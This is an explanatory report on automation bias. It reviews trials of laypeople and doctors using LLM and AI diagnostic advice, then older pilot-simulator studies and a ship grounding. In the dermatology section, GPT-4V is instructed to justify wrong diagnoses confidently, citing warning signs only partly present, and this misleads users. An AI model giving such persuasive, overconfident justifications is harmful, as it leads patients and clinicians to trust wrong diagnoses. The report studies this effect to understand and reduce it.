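A much larger Chinese trial made this comparison with newer models. Its registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, lists 6,360 participants in two groups. One group used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (V3 or R1). The other used a search engine such as Baidu, Google or Bing, and could not use a named chatbot.

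Each participant read one of 48 short cases, suggested up to three diagnoses and chose one of four levels of care. They then used the assigned tool and answered again. Because everyone answered twice, the researchers can see how often a tool corrected a wrong decision and how often it turned a right decision into a wrong one. A change from right to wrong would be direct evidence of a commission error, which the Oxford trial couldn't provide because its participants answered only after getting help. According to Syfrah (2025), a website that reproduces trial records, there were 12 cases at each level of urgency, so a quarter were emergencies. The researchers also gave the cases to 33 experienced doctors and to four models working alone.

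The trial finished on 1 July 2025, but its registry entry, last updated in November 2025, contains no results. The researchers submitted the entry more than four months after the trial ended, so registration can't show that they chose their measures of success before seeing the data.

One of the exclusion rules could favour the chatbot. The researchers excluded people in the search group who finished in under three minutes, but people in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six. The higher cutoff may be justified, since a chatbot can take a while to write its answer. But it could also exclude those who checked the chatbot's advice least, such as somebody who asked DeepSeek one question, accepted the reply and finished in five minutes.

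## How much does expertise protect?

Doctors can check an AI system's answer about a mole against years of training that most patients lack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments to test how much difference this training makes. *Nature Medicine* published their paper, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, in August 2026. One experiment involved 623 members of the public and the other 153 primary care physicians. Everyone diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, with and without help from AI. The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students.

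The diagnoses came from image-recognition models that the researchers had trained. Each participant saw them in one of four forms: with only a confidence level, with a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, with similar photographs, or with a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it each photograph and its diagnosis, and told it to justify the diagnosis briefly, listing only features it was certain of. Wrong diagnoses therefore also came with an argument in their favour. An ordinary chatbot might have expressed some doubt, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident.

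### What the explanations did to lay users

The lay participants read a short guide to melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and then judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right about ten and wrong about two for every participant, an accuracy of 83.3%. Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it.

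The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their own answers without AI.

| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

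The LLM explanations brought both the largest gain and the largest loss. The net effect was still positive because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong.

Most of the loss came from the wrong diagnosis itself, which lowered accuracy by 14.6 points even without an explanation. Adding the LLM's explanation lowered it by another 6.5 points. The extra gain from explanations when the advice was right and the extra loss when it was wrong could each have been due to chance. But the gap between people's accuracy with right and wrong advice was significantly wider with LLM explanations than with the diagnosis alone, so the explanations made people's accuracy depend more on the AI's.

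Nearly all the benefit was in recognising harmless moles. Across the four forms of advice, people correctly identified 11.1 percentage points more harmless moles with AI, which meant fewer false alarms. They identified only 0.5 points more melanomas, a difference that could easily be chance.

The misleading explanations were hard to fault by looking at the photograph. GPT-4V rarely invented a feature, but it often cited warning signs that were only partly present or hard to make out. In one case, the AI had called an unusual but harmless mole a melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a lay user who looked for it in a slightly lopsided mole would probably find it. When the AI was wrong, the LLM explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

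### When would the explanations stop helping?

The gain and the loss can be combined to estimate how accurate the AI has to be for lay users to benefit. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the average change in their accuracy with LLM explanations is:

change = 13.4 × a − 21.1 × (1 − a)

The net benefit of AI advice is zero when a = 21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1), or about 61%. Below that, people would do better without AI. Compared with a bare diagnosis, an LLM explanation adds 4.8 points when the AI is right and subtracts 6.5 when it is wrong, so the explanation is better if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time.

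Both estimates assume that the gains and losses would stay the same if the AI were less accurate, but they might change, because people who kept noticing mistakes would probably follow it less. The estimates also assume that the AI's errors would be as hard to spot as those in this experiment, and that half the moles people ask about are melanomas, which is far from true in ordinary life.

These accuracy figures also count all mistakes equally. If the AI is right 83.3% of the time, as in the experiment, then for every 1,200 photographs, LLM explanations would produce about 134 extra right answers where the AI was right and 42 extra wrong ones where it was wrong, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. If the mistakes the AI caused were, on average, more than 3.2 times as harmful as the ones it prevented, its advice would do more harm than good despite raising accuracy. This could happen if it mostly prevented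 needless visits to the doctor and mostly caused people to ignore a melanoma. It doesn't seem to have happened in the experiment, since the share of melanomas people recognised hardly changed.

### Were the physicians really immune?

The physicians had a much harder task. They saw a photograph with no patient history and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Most of the photographs showed one of four conditions, including eczema and Lyme disease, and the rest showed one of 30 others. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without the AI, and their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points when they used it.

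When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the study for MIT, presents this as clinicians catching the AI's errors. That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians were right 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could fall very little, far less than that of lay users, who were right 69.7% of the time.

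Accuracy is also a poor measure of deference on an open-ended task. Suppose a photograph shows eczema. A physician first writes "psoriasis", sees that the AI has suggested ringworm, and changes the answer to "ringworm". The physician has followed wrong advice, but the score stays at zero because both answers are wrong. The lay experiment had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer gave up the right one, which lowered accuracy.

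A trial in *JAMA Dermatology* shows how much the task matters. Lutton (2026) reports that members of the public correctly named the condition in a photograph 7.9% of the time with ordinary web searches and 22.8% of the time with an AI tool. A panel of dermatologists was right 36.2% of the time. The lay users' accuracy with web searches was so low that wrong advice could hardly have reduced it.

The medical students are a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was also right. After adjustment for factors such as age and knowledge of skin disease, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential. People who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely to be deferential than those who knew less.

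This supports the idea that expertise helps, but the measure mixes deference with ability, because someone who ignored the AI and misdiagnosed the difficult photographs unaided would also count as deferential. Deference also did not fall steadily with years in practice. In the paper's analysis, people with 10–20 years of experience were less deferential than those with one to three, but people with more than 20 years were not measurably different from the one-to-three-year group. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's DBMI, the lead author's department, nevertheless states that resilience "scaled directly" with clinical experience.

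### How an expert reads an explanation

Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. People with less experience may treat the explanation as another reason to believe the diagnosis. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has an irregular border knows how irregular harmless moles can be. A lay user may look at the photograph again, see an irregular border, and consider the explanation confirmed.

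The experiments did not test this mechanism directly, but one result fits it well. LLM explanations brought physicians' confidence more in line with their accuracy, raising the correlation between the two from 0.08 without AI to 0.49. The opposite happened to lay users when the AI was wrong. The explanations seem to have helped physicians judge their own answers, even though they did not improve accuracy more than a diagnosis alone did.

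In another experiment, explanations did make specialists more accurate. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and a short description. Some worked alone, and others saw GPT-4's diagnosis, its list of the five most likely diagnoses, or its step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 points over the plain diagnosis.

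Unlike the skin explanations, this reasoning led up to the model's own diagnosis, so a radiologist could look for the faulty step. But GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain diagnosis). When Spitzer and colleagues limited the comparison to cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. A separate analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

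When the LLM's diagnosis was wrong, 25–31% of the radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis gave the same wrong answer, as did 30% of those who saw the step-by-step reasoning. Among those who saw the list of five, 63–80% gave the wrong diagnosis at the top. This is surprising, because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one idea too early. These percentages rest on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided. Even so, radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience were clearly far from catching every error.

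Expertise also has to be in the right subject. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) showed chest X-rays with AI diagnoses to 33 people, mostly doctors, with some medical students. Only 12% specialised in radiology. Half the participants trusted false diagnoses. The survey was small and did not measure how well participants read X-rays without AI, but it suggests that a psychiatrist checking an X-ray report may be in much the same position as a patient.

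People with less expertise often also have the most to gain from AI. According to *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, an LLM's suggestions about rare blood diseases improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit. A junior doctor therefore has good reason to consult the model, but is also less able to tell when it is wrong.

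### Seeing the AI's answer first

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's diagnosis. In half the conditions, participants made their own diagnosis first. In the other half, they saw the AI's diagnosis along with the photograph and later reconsidered their answer with the AI hidden.

Seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of participants who deferred to it. Among lay users, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with LLM explanations. Xu told Columbia DBMI that LLM explanations presented first had "produced particularly strong deference" in physicians. If so, physicians' knowledge is most useful when they have already applied it to the case, which is why the researchers recommend deciding before seeing the AI's advice.

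These experiments don't establish the order effect. None of the increases was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so a 19-point difference amounts to only three or four people. Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay users and physicians alike. The effect is still plausible, and it would matter a good deal in a busy clinic where the AI's answer is already on the screen when the doctor opens the file.

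### Doctors given wrong advice on purpose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in an LLM's advice. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources. For half the physicians, the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors.

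Physicians given the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors, so the effect on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large. If the flawed-advice group did as well as the others on the three untouched cases, its physicians still diagnosed most of the flawed ones correctly (about 62%), but the errors lowered their accuracy on those cases by nearly 30 percentage points.

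Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average therefore includes people who may never have seen the errors, and the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been larger. But an LLM that is wrong in half of all cases is much less accurate than ChatGPT-4o normally is, so the trial measures how doctors respond to errors, not how often errors would mislead them in practice.

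The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the physicians with flawed advice may have done worse than they would have alone, or they may only have missed the help that the others received. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study that included a baseline without AI. Among 223 healthcare professionals, correct AI advice made a correct decision far more likely, while wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below that baseline. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agreed with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify.

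The problem persisted with a newer model and more participants. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw warning cues about how reliable the advice was, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. So the physicians without the cues made mistakes they were capable of avoiding, and their AI training was not enough to make them look harder at the cases with errors. Experiments have also found automation bias in trained pilots.

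Experts also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers. In the NOHARM study, doctors left out appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested, and many participants in the Oxford trial left out relevant conditions that the LLM had suggested. A doctor who is sceptical of everything an LLM suggests will catch more of its errors but also reject much of its good advice.

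### Does relying on AI wear the skill away?

If expertise protects doctors because they can work out the answer themselves, it may protect them less once they stop doing so. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious areas on the screen. In the study Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before they began using such a tool routinely, and in 22.4% of those they did without it afterwards.

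That would mean doctors detect adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Doctors also need to be able to find adenomas without help to notice one the AI has failed to mark, so a decline in this skill could lead to more omission errors even when the tool is on.

But the study only compared results before and after, and Sánchez classes it as a signal that needs further testing. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones, for example in age or reason for the examination, and staffing or workload may have changed. Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill and paid less attention when no marks appeared on the screen, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the tool for several months and then test both groups without it.

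The tool's benefit while it is running may also outweigh the possible loss of skill. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A hospital that always has the tool available could accept some loss of unaided skill and still find more adenomas than before. But doctors who had lost skill would find fewer than before if the tool broke down or they moved to a clinic without one.

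It is unclear how far any of this applies to chatbots. Spotting a growth on a moving image is a visual skill that may fade within months, while knowledge of which drugs are dangerous together may last for years. Of the nine studies at the centre of Sánchez's review, only the colonoscopy study tested whether doctors kept their skill after using AI, and its tool was not an LLM. Medical students might be affected more than experienced doctors, because a student who always asks an LLM first may never learn enough to notice its mistakes.

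## What did experiments with pilots find?

Decades before doctors could consult LLMs, researchers were studying how trained people miss the failures of a machine that usually works. They did much of this research in flight simulators, because airliners were becoming highly automated. They were worried about accidents like the crash of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401.

On the night of 29 December 1972, a Lockheed TriStar was approaching Miami when a light that should have confirmed the position of the nose wheel failed to come on because its two bulbs had burned out. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet, set the autopilot to hold that height, and focused on the light. Somebody probably pushed a control column by accident, which released the autopilot's hold on altitude, and the plane began to descend gradually. A half-second chime signalled that it had strayed 250 feet from the chosen height, but nobody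 reacted. Seconds before the impact, the first officer said "We did something to the altitude" and asked whether they were still at 2,000 feet. The crash killed 101 of the 176 people on board, including two who died later. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 1973.

The Board blamed the crew for not monitoring their instruments during the last four minutes, and found that the problem with the light had distracted them. These findings don't establish how much their reliance on the autopilot contributed. Anyone absorbed in a fault might neglect the altimeter, but the crew could hardly all have turned to the light if one of them had been flying by hand. To separate the effects of distraction and automation, researchers needed to vary one while holding the other constant.

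### Watching a monitor that usually works

By the 1970s, NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents had a category for complacency, but nobody had shown experimentally how it affected performance. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first such evidence, from two experiments with 40 people. In a flight simulation on a personal computer, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target centred and pumped fuel between tanks, while an automated system monitored four meters for faults.

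*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 adult participants. When a pointer on one of the meters drifted from its normal position, the automated monitor usually detected the fault, showed a red warning light and corrected it within four seconds. When the monitor missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

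There were 16 faults in every ten-minute block. For half the participants, the monitor's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for some of them and 9 for the others. For the other half, the monitor alternated between these two levels. Average reliability was therefore about 72% in both groups, and only consistency differed. The researchers told all participants that the monitor was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed, but also to concentrate on the other two tasks.

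The researchers expected consistency to cause trouble because of an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People often form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. They are less likely to settle on a fixed view of a monitor whose performance keeps changing.

The results matched this prediction. In the first ten-minute block, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the monitor's failures they caught. In all 11 later blocks, the group with variable reliability caught significantly more. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the monitor off without changing anything else. The constant group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the variable group. Both groups had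 detected faults well when they practised without automation, so the constant group did not lack the skill.

Within the constant group, people whose monitor caught 9 of 16 faults did not differ significantly from those whose monitor caught 14. This is surprising, because people whose monitor missed seven faults in ten minutes had many reminders to watch it. But with about six people at each level of reliability, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

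The constant group could apparently have checked the meters more without doing much worse on its other tasks, since the variable group had the same three tasks and caught more failures with no significant loss in tracking or fuel management. The constant group's missed failures alone would not prove that it checked too little, because people with three tasks have to look away from the meters sometimes and may sensibly spend their effort elsewhere. Someone who glanced at the meters every 20 seconds would miss about half of the faults that last ten seconds.

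When the participants had only to watch the monitor, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. This rules out the simplest explanations, such as that the faults were too hard to see. Constant reliability reduced detection only when other work competed for people's attention.

The layout of the screen was another possible explanation for the poor monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) point out in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* that earlier experiments had always put the automated task at the edge of the display, away from the manual ones. Singh and colleagues moved it to the centre, but people still monitored it poorly when its reliability was constant, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey.

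Giving people a task back from time to time improved their monitoring of the automation. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested systems that shift a task between the computer and the person during a flight. Monitoring improved whether a model or the person's own performance determined the timing of the shifts.

### Obeying an aid against the gauges

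The monitor in these experiments could fail only by staying silent. In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested an aid that could also give a wrong instruction. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report for NASA.

Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The researchers had told this group that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

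Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), known as omission errors, while those without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Students with the aid also made commission errors by following its wrong instructions, on average 3.92 times out of six (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and 23% made all six. The other group couldn't make commission errors because it had no aid to follow.

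The aid still improved the students' overall score:

| What the aid did | Events | Average right, with the aid | Average right, without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The "about 6" is the unaided group's total minus the other two scores. The rows are scored differently because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button.

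The aid led its users to give about 11 more right responses on the events it handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 it got wrong. If those rates stayed the same, an aid that was right less than about 80% of the time would have made the students worse overall. This aid was right 88% of the time. The 80% estimate counts all mistakes equally, as does the break-even estimate for skin diagnoses.

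Students underestimated the aid's reliability, so their errors did not come from overestimating it. The aid announced 94% of events, but students thought on average that it announced about 81%. They similarly underestimated how often its instructions were correct, yet followed most of the wrong ones.

Their attitude to responsibility predicted errors better. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The more often students thought the aid gave wrong instructions, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. But the students answered these questions after the flights, so some may have concluded that the aid was responsible because they had followed it.

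### The engine fire that wasn't there

In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots who flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials. They chose pilots because students in a laboratory have no flying experience and nothing at stake in a simulated crash.

The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, according to Aviation Today. During one flight, the warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots before the flights that they could check five other indicators of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

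Some pilots also remembered evidence that had never appeared. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, calls this "phantom memory" and reports it from both the 1998 study and a later one with two-pilot crews. The pilots recalled seeing several indicators of a fire and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier suggests that experience can contribute to this mistake, because experienced pilots know what a real fire looks like on the instruments and may see what they expect.

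The shutdowns alone do not prove blind trust. An airliner can usually keep flying after losing an engine, but a real fire can destroy the aircraft, so a pilot with doubts might still shut the engine down. Pilots in a simulator also expect emergencies. But a pilot acting out of caution would know that the other indicators had not confirmed the fire. The false memories suggest that some pilots never registered this, or lost track of it after deciding. Because of such false memories, researchers can't rely on people's later accounts to find out whether they checked.

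An earlier step in automation may have had a similar effect. Aviation Today describes a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment automatically sensed the state of the aircraft. Unlike the false-fire test, this study included a group with less automation for comparison.

Mosier reports that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The researchers also tried to create this feeling by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but doing so had no significant effect.

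Later work by Mosier and others shows that pilots do respond to conflicting information if they have time. When indicators disagreed, pilots took longer to reach a diagnosis, looked at more information and double-checked more of it. Under time pressure, they searched significantly less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. The pilots knew how to check, but a real engine fire leaves little time for it.

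### Does a second person help?

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this safeguard with 144 students, 48 of whom flew alone and 96 in pairs. The students flew the same kind of simulated flight, and the aid again failed to report six events and gave six wrong instructions.

On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither figure differed significantly between pairs and people working alone.

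If two people each missed 31% of events independently, and each spoke up about anything the other had missed, the pair should miss only about 10%. The pairs missed far more than that. One explanation is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share a task. Another is that both members of a pair were distracted at the same moments or trusted the same aid. Several people were in the cockpit of Flight 401, but the same light had drawn their attention.

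The student acting as co-pilot was also distracted by up to 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties, while the "pilot" did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. A real co-pilot is trained to monitor a colleague and might have done better. A parallel NASA study found the same errors in crews of professional pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison. It therefore shows that two trained people can make these mistakes together, but not whether having a second pilot reduces them.

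### Warning people about the bias

The same experiment compared three kinds of training. One group learned it could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map. A second learned it must check them. A third learned the same as the second, and also what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. Half the participants in each group also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

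| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
| --- | --- |
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a statistically significant difference, reducing commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Telling students that they must check did not help significantly, and neither did the word "Verify", perhaps because it appeared with every instruction, like a standard disclaimer.

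No form of training reduced omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid fails to alert them to it. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, while a missing alert gives them no prompt to look at the gauges. To catch the problem, they would have to watch the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to take over. Knowing about the bias doesn't make it easier to keep watching while tracking a moving target.

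### Parasuraman and Manzey's account

Researchers had usually treated complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a faulty mental shortcut. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that both depend largely on how people allocate attention.

People with several tasks can't watch everything, so their attention tends to move away from whatever seems to be working. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so looking elsewhere seems sensible, and they check a little less. This can continue until the system fails. They may then start checking more again, but only if they notice the failure.

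This account explains why people in the monitoring experiments caught failures efficiently when they had only one task, and why the constant group fell behind only after the first ten minutes. It also explains why moving the display to the centre didn't solve the problem, since people can look towards something without taking it in. People don't have to be lazy or believe the machine is perfect for this to happen. The review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice did not remove it.

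Shifting attention away from a task is also the main reason to automate it. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people used the freed attention to do their other tasks better. They tracked a target more accurately when the computer took over either fuel management or watching the meters, and they watched the meters better when it handled one of the other tasks. These benefits faded with practice, but people showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the automated task back after ten minutes. Skitka's students, by contrast, tracked no better with the aid than without it and found the experiment just as difficult.

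Lack of attention explains commission errors less completely. Later research distinguishes three ways people come to follow a wrong instruction. They may not check all the relevant information, they may look at a gauge that contradicts the instruction but fail to take in what it shows, or they may understand the contradiction and decide that the computer is more likely to be right. More attention to the gauge would not correct this last error, because it is a misjudgement about which source to believe.

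The experiments with students and pilots can't show how common each of these was, because they recorded what people did, not what they looked at. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right, so anyone who noticed a contradiction had no good reason to side with the aid, and a lapse of attention is the more likely explanation. The explanation is less clear for the pilots with the false fire warning. Their phantom memories could have come from glancing without taking anything in, or from a story they put together after acting.

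### A mixed result with airline pilots

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether controlling a system by hand helps people notice problems sooner, as it should if automation draws attention away from the controls. In a simple tracking task, people who actively controlled the system noticed changes in how it behaved faster than people who only watched. But in a simulator of a large jet, those who only watched were quicker to notice that the plane was leaving its course, possibly because flying it by hand took so much effort.

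Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025) tested 20 airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engined plane (*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*). Each pilot faced two gradual problems, a failing engine and a build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The researchers told the pilots that the study was about how realistic the simulator was, and asked them to call out anything unusual.

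The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure whether or not the autopilot was on. With it on, 13 of the 20 first noticed the engine's pressure reading fall. Seven did when flying by hand, while most first felt the plane rolling and turning. This supports the idea that automation frees attention for the instruments. It also shows that the freed attention can make up for the lost feel of the controls, at least when an instrument displays the problem.

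No instrument clearly showed the ice. Pilots noticed it after an average of 78 seconds on autopilot and 70 seconds by hand, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But on autopilot, eight of the 20 pilots noticed the problem only when the plane began to stall (lose lift), compared with two when flying by hand. Those two seem to have been making much the same corrections for the ice as the autopilot, without realising it.

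Unlike in the 1993 experiments, the autopilot did not fail. It kept the plane level as ice built up, which hid the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. Its corrections moved the control column, as they do in most current aircraft, though newer models are changing to controls that stay still. Two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column during the automated icing flight failed to notice the problem before the stall, compared with six of the seven with their hands off it. The pilots had chosen whether to hold the column, so those who did may have been more watchful to begin with.

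## What did ship groundings show about trusted navigation equipment?

In June 1995, navigation equipment on the cruise ship Royal Majesty showed the wrong position for more than a day before anyone noticed, far longer than the minute or so that the autopilot masked a growing problem in the icing test. The ship, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground on a shoal about 10 nautical miles (19 km) east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

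The US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the voyage from the ship's records and the officers' testimony.

### How the ship lost its position

The Royal Majesty left St George's, Bermuda, at noon on 9 June. A GPS receiver calculated the ship's position from satellite signals, and the autopilot used that position to follow a programmed track. About 52 minutes into the voyage, the antenna cable came loose from its connector. The receiver briefly regained satellite positions, then lost them permanently soon after 1 pm.

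The receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, which means estimating a ship's position from its last known location, compass heading and speed. The estimate did not correct for wind or current. An east-north-easterly wind was pushing the ship off its track at an average of about half a nautical mile an hour, too slowly for anyone on board to feel. The ship sailed on estimated positions for about 33 hours, based on the times in the NTSB's report. The NTSB says the error lasted more than 34 hours, but that is the length of the whole voyage.

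The receiver did give a warning, a one-second chirp like a wristwatch alarm. It then displayed "DR" (dead reckoning) and "SOL" (no valid satellite solution) in letters much smaller than the position. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch could spend most of the shift. It also had a switch to set off a louder external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

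The main console showed no change because the makers of the receiver and the autopilot had made different assumptions. Raytheon's receiver marked its estimated positions as invalid, but STN Atlas had not programmed its autopilot to read that mark. The autopilot's designers expected a receiver that lost its satellite signal to send blanks or repeat the same position. Instead, the estimates kept changing plausibly as the ship moved, so the autopilot steered by them and the console showed the ship on course.

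### Checks that shared the same error

The officers did check the ship's position, but most of their checks relied on the faulty receiver. Every hour they plotted the position on a paper chart, using coordinates from the GPS. The captain came to the bridge several times and looked at both the chart and the map on the radar screen. The chart and the map agreed because both showed the GPS estimates.

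The autopilot also made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and set off a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. This was a useful check while the GPS receiver was using satellites. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning as well, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they would have agreed however far the ship had drifted.

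The officers had reason to expect that a GPS failure would be obvious. On earlier voyages, GPS positions had sometimes become unreliable for a few minutes, which usually set off the loud alarm and made the radar map jump around. This time neither happened. The officers probably took this to mean that the GPS was working, much as the prescribers with faulty software took a missing alert to mean that a prescription was safe.

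Two other instruments could have exposed the error. One was Loran-C, a navigation system that uses radio stations on land, which showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 5 pm and 6 pm on the second day and found the two positions about a mile apart. If the drift was steady, the ship was already about 14 miles off course by then, and a careful comparison should have shown a much larger gap. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems. The second officer considered Loran-C a backup in case the GPS failed, so he would have had to know that the GPS had failed before he used it.

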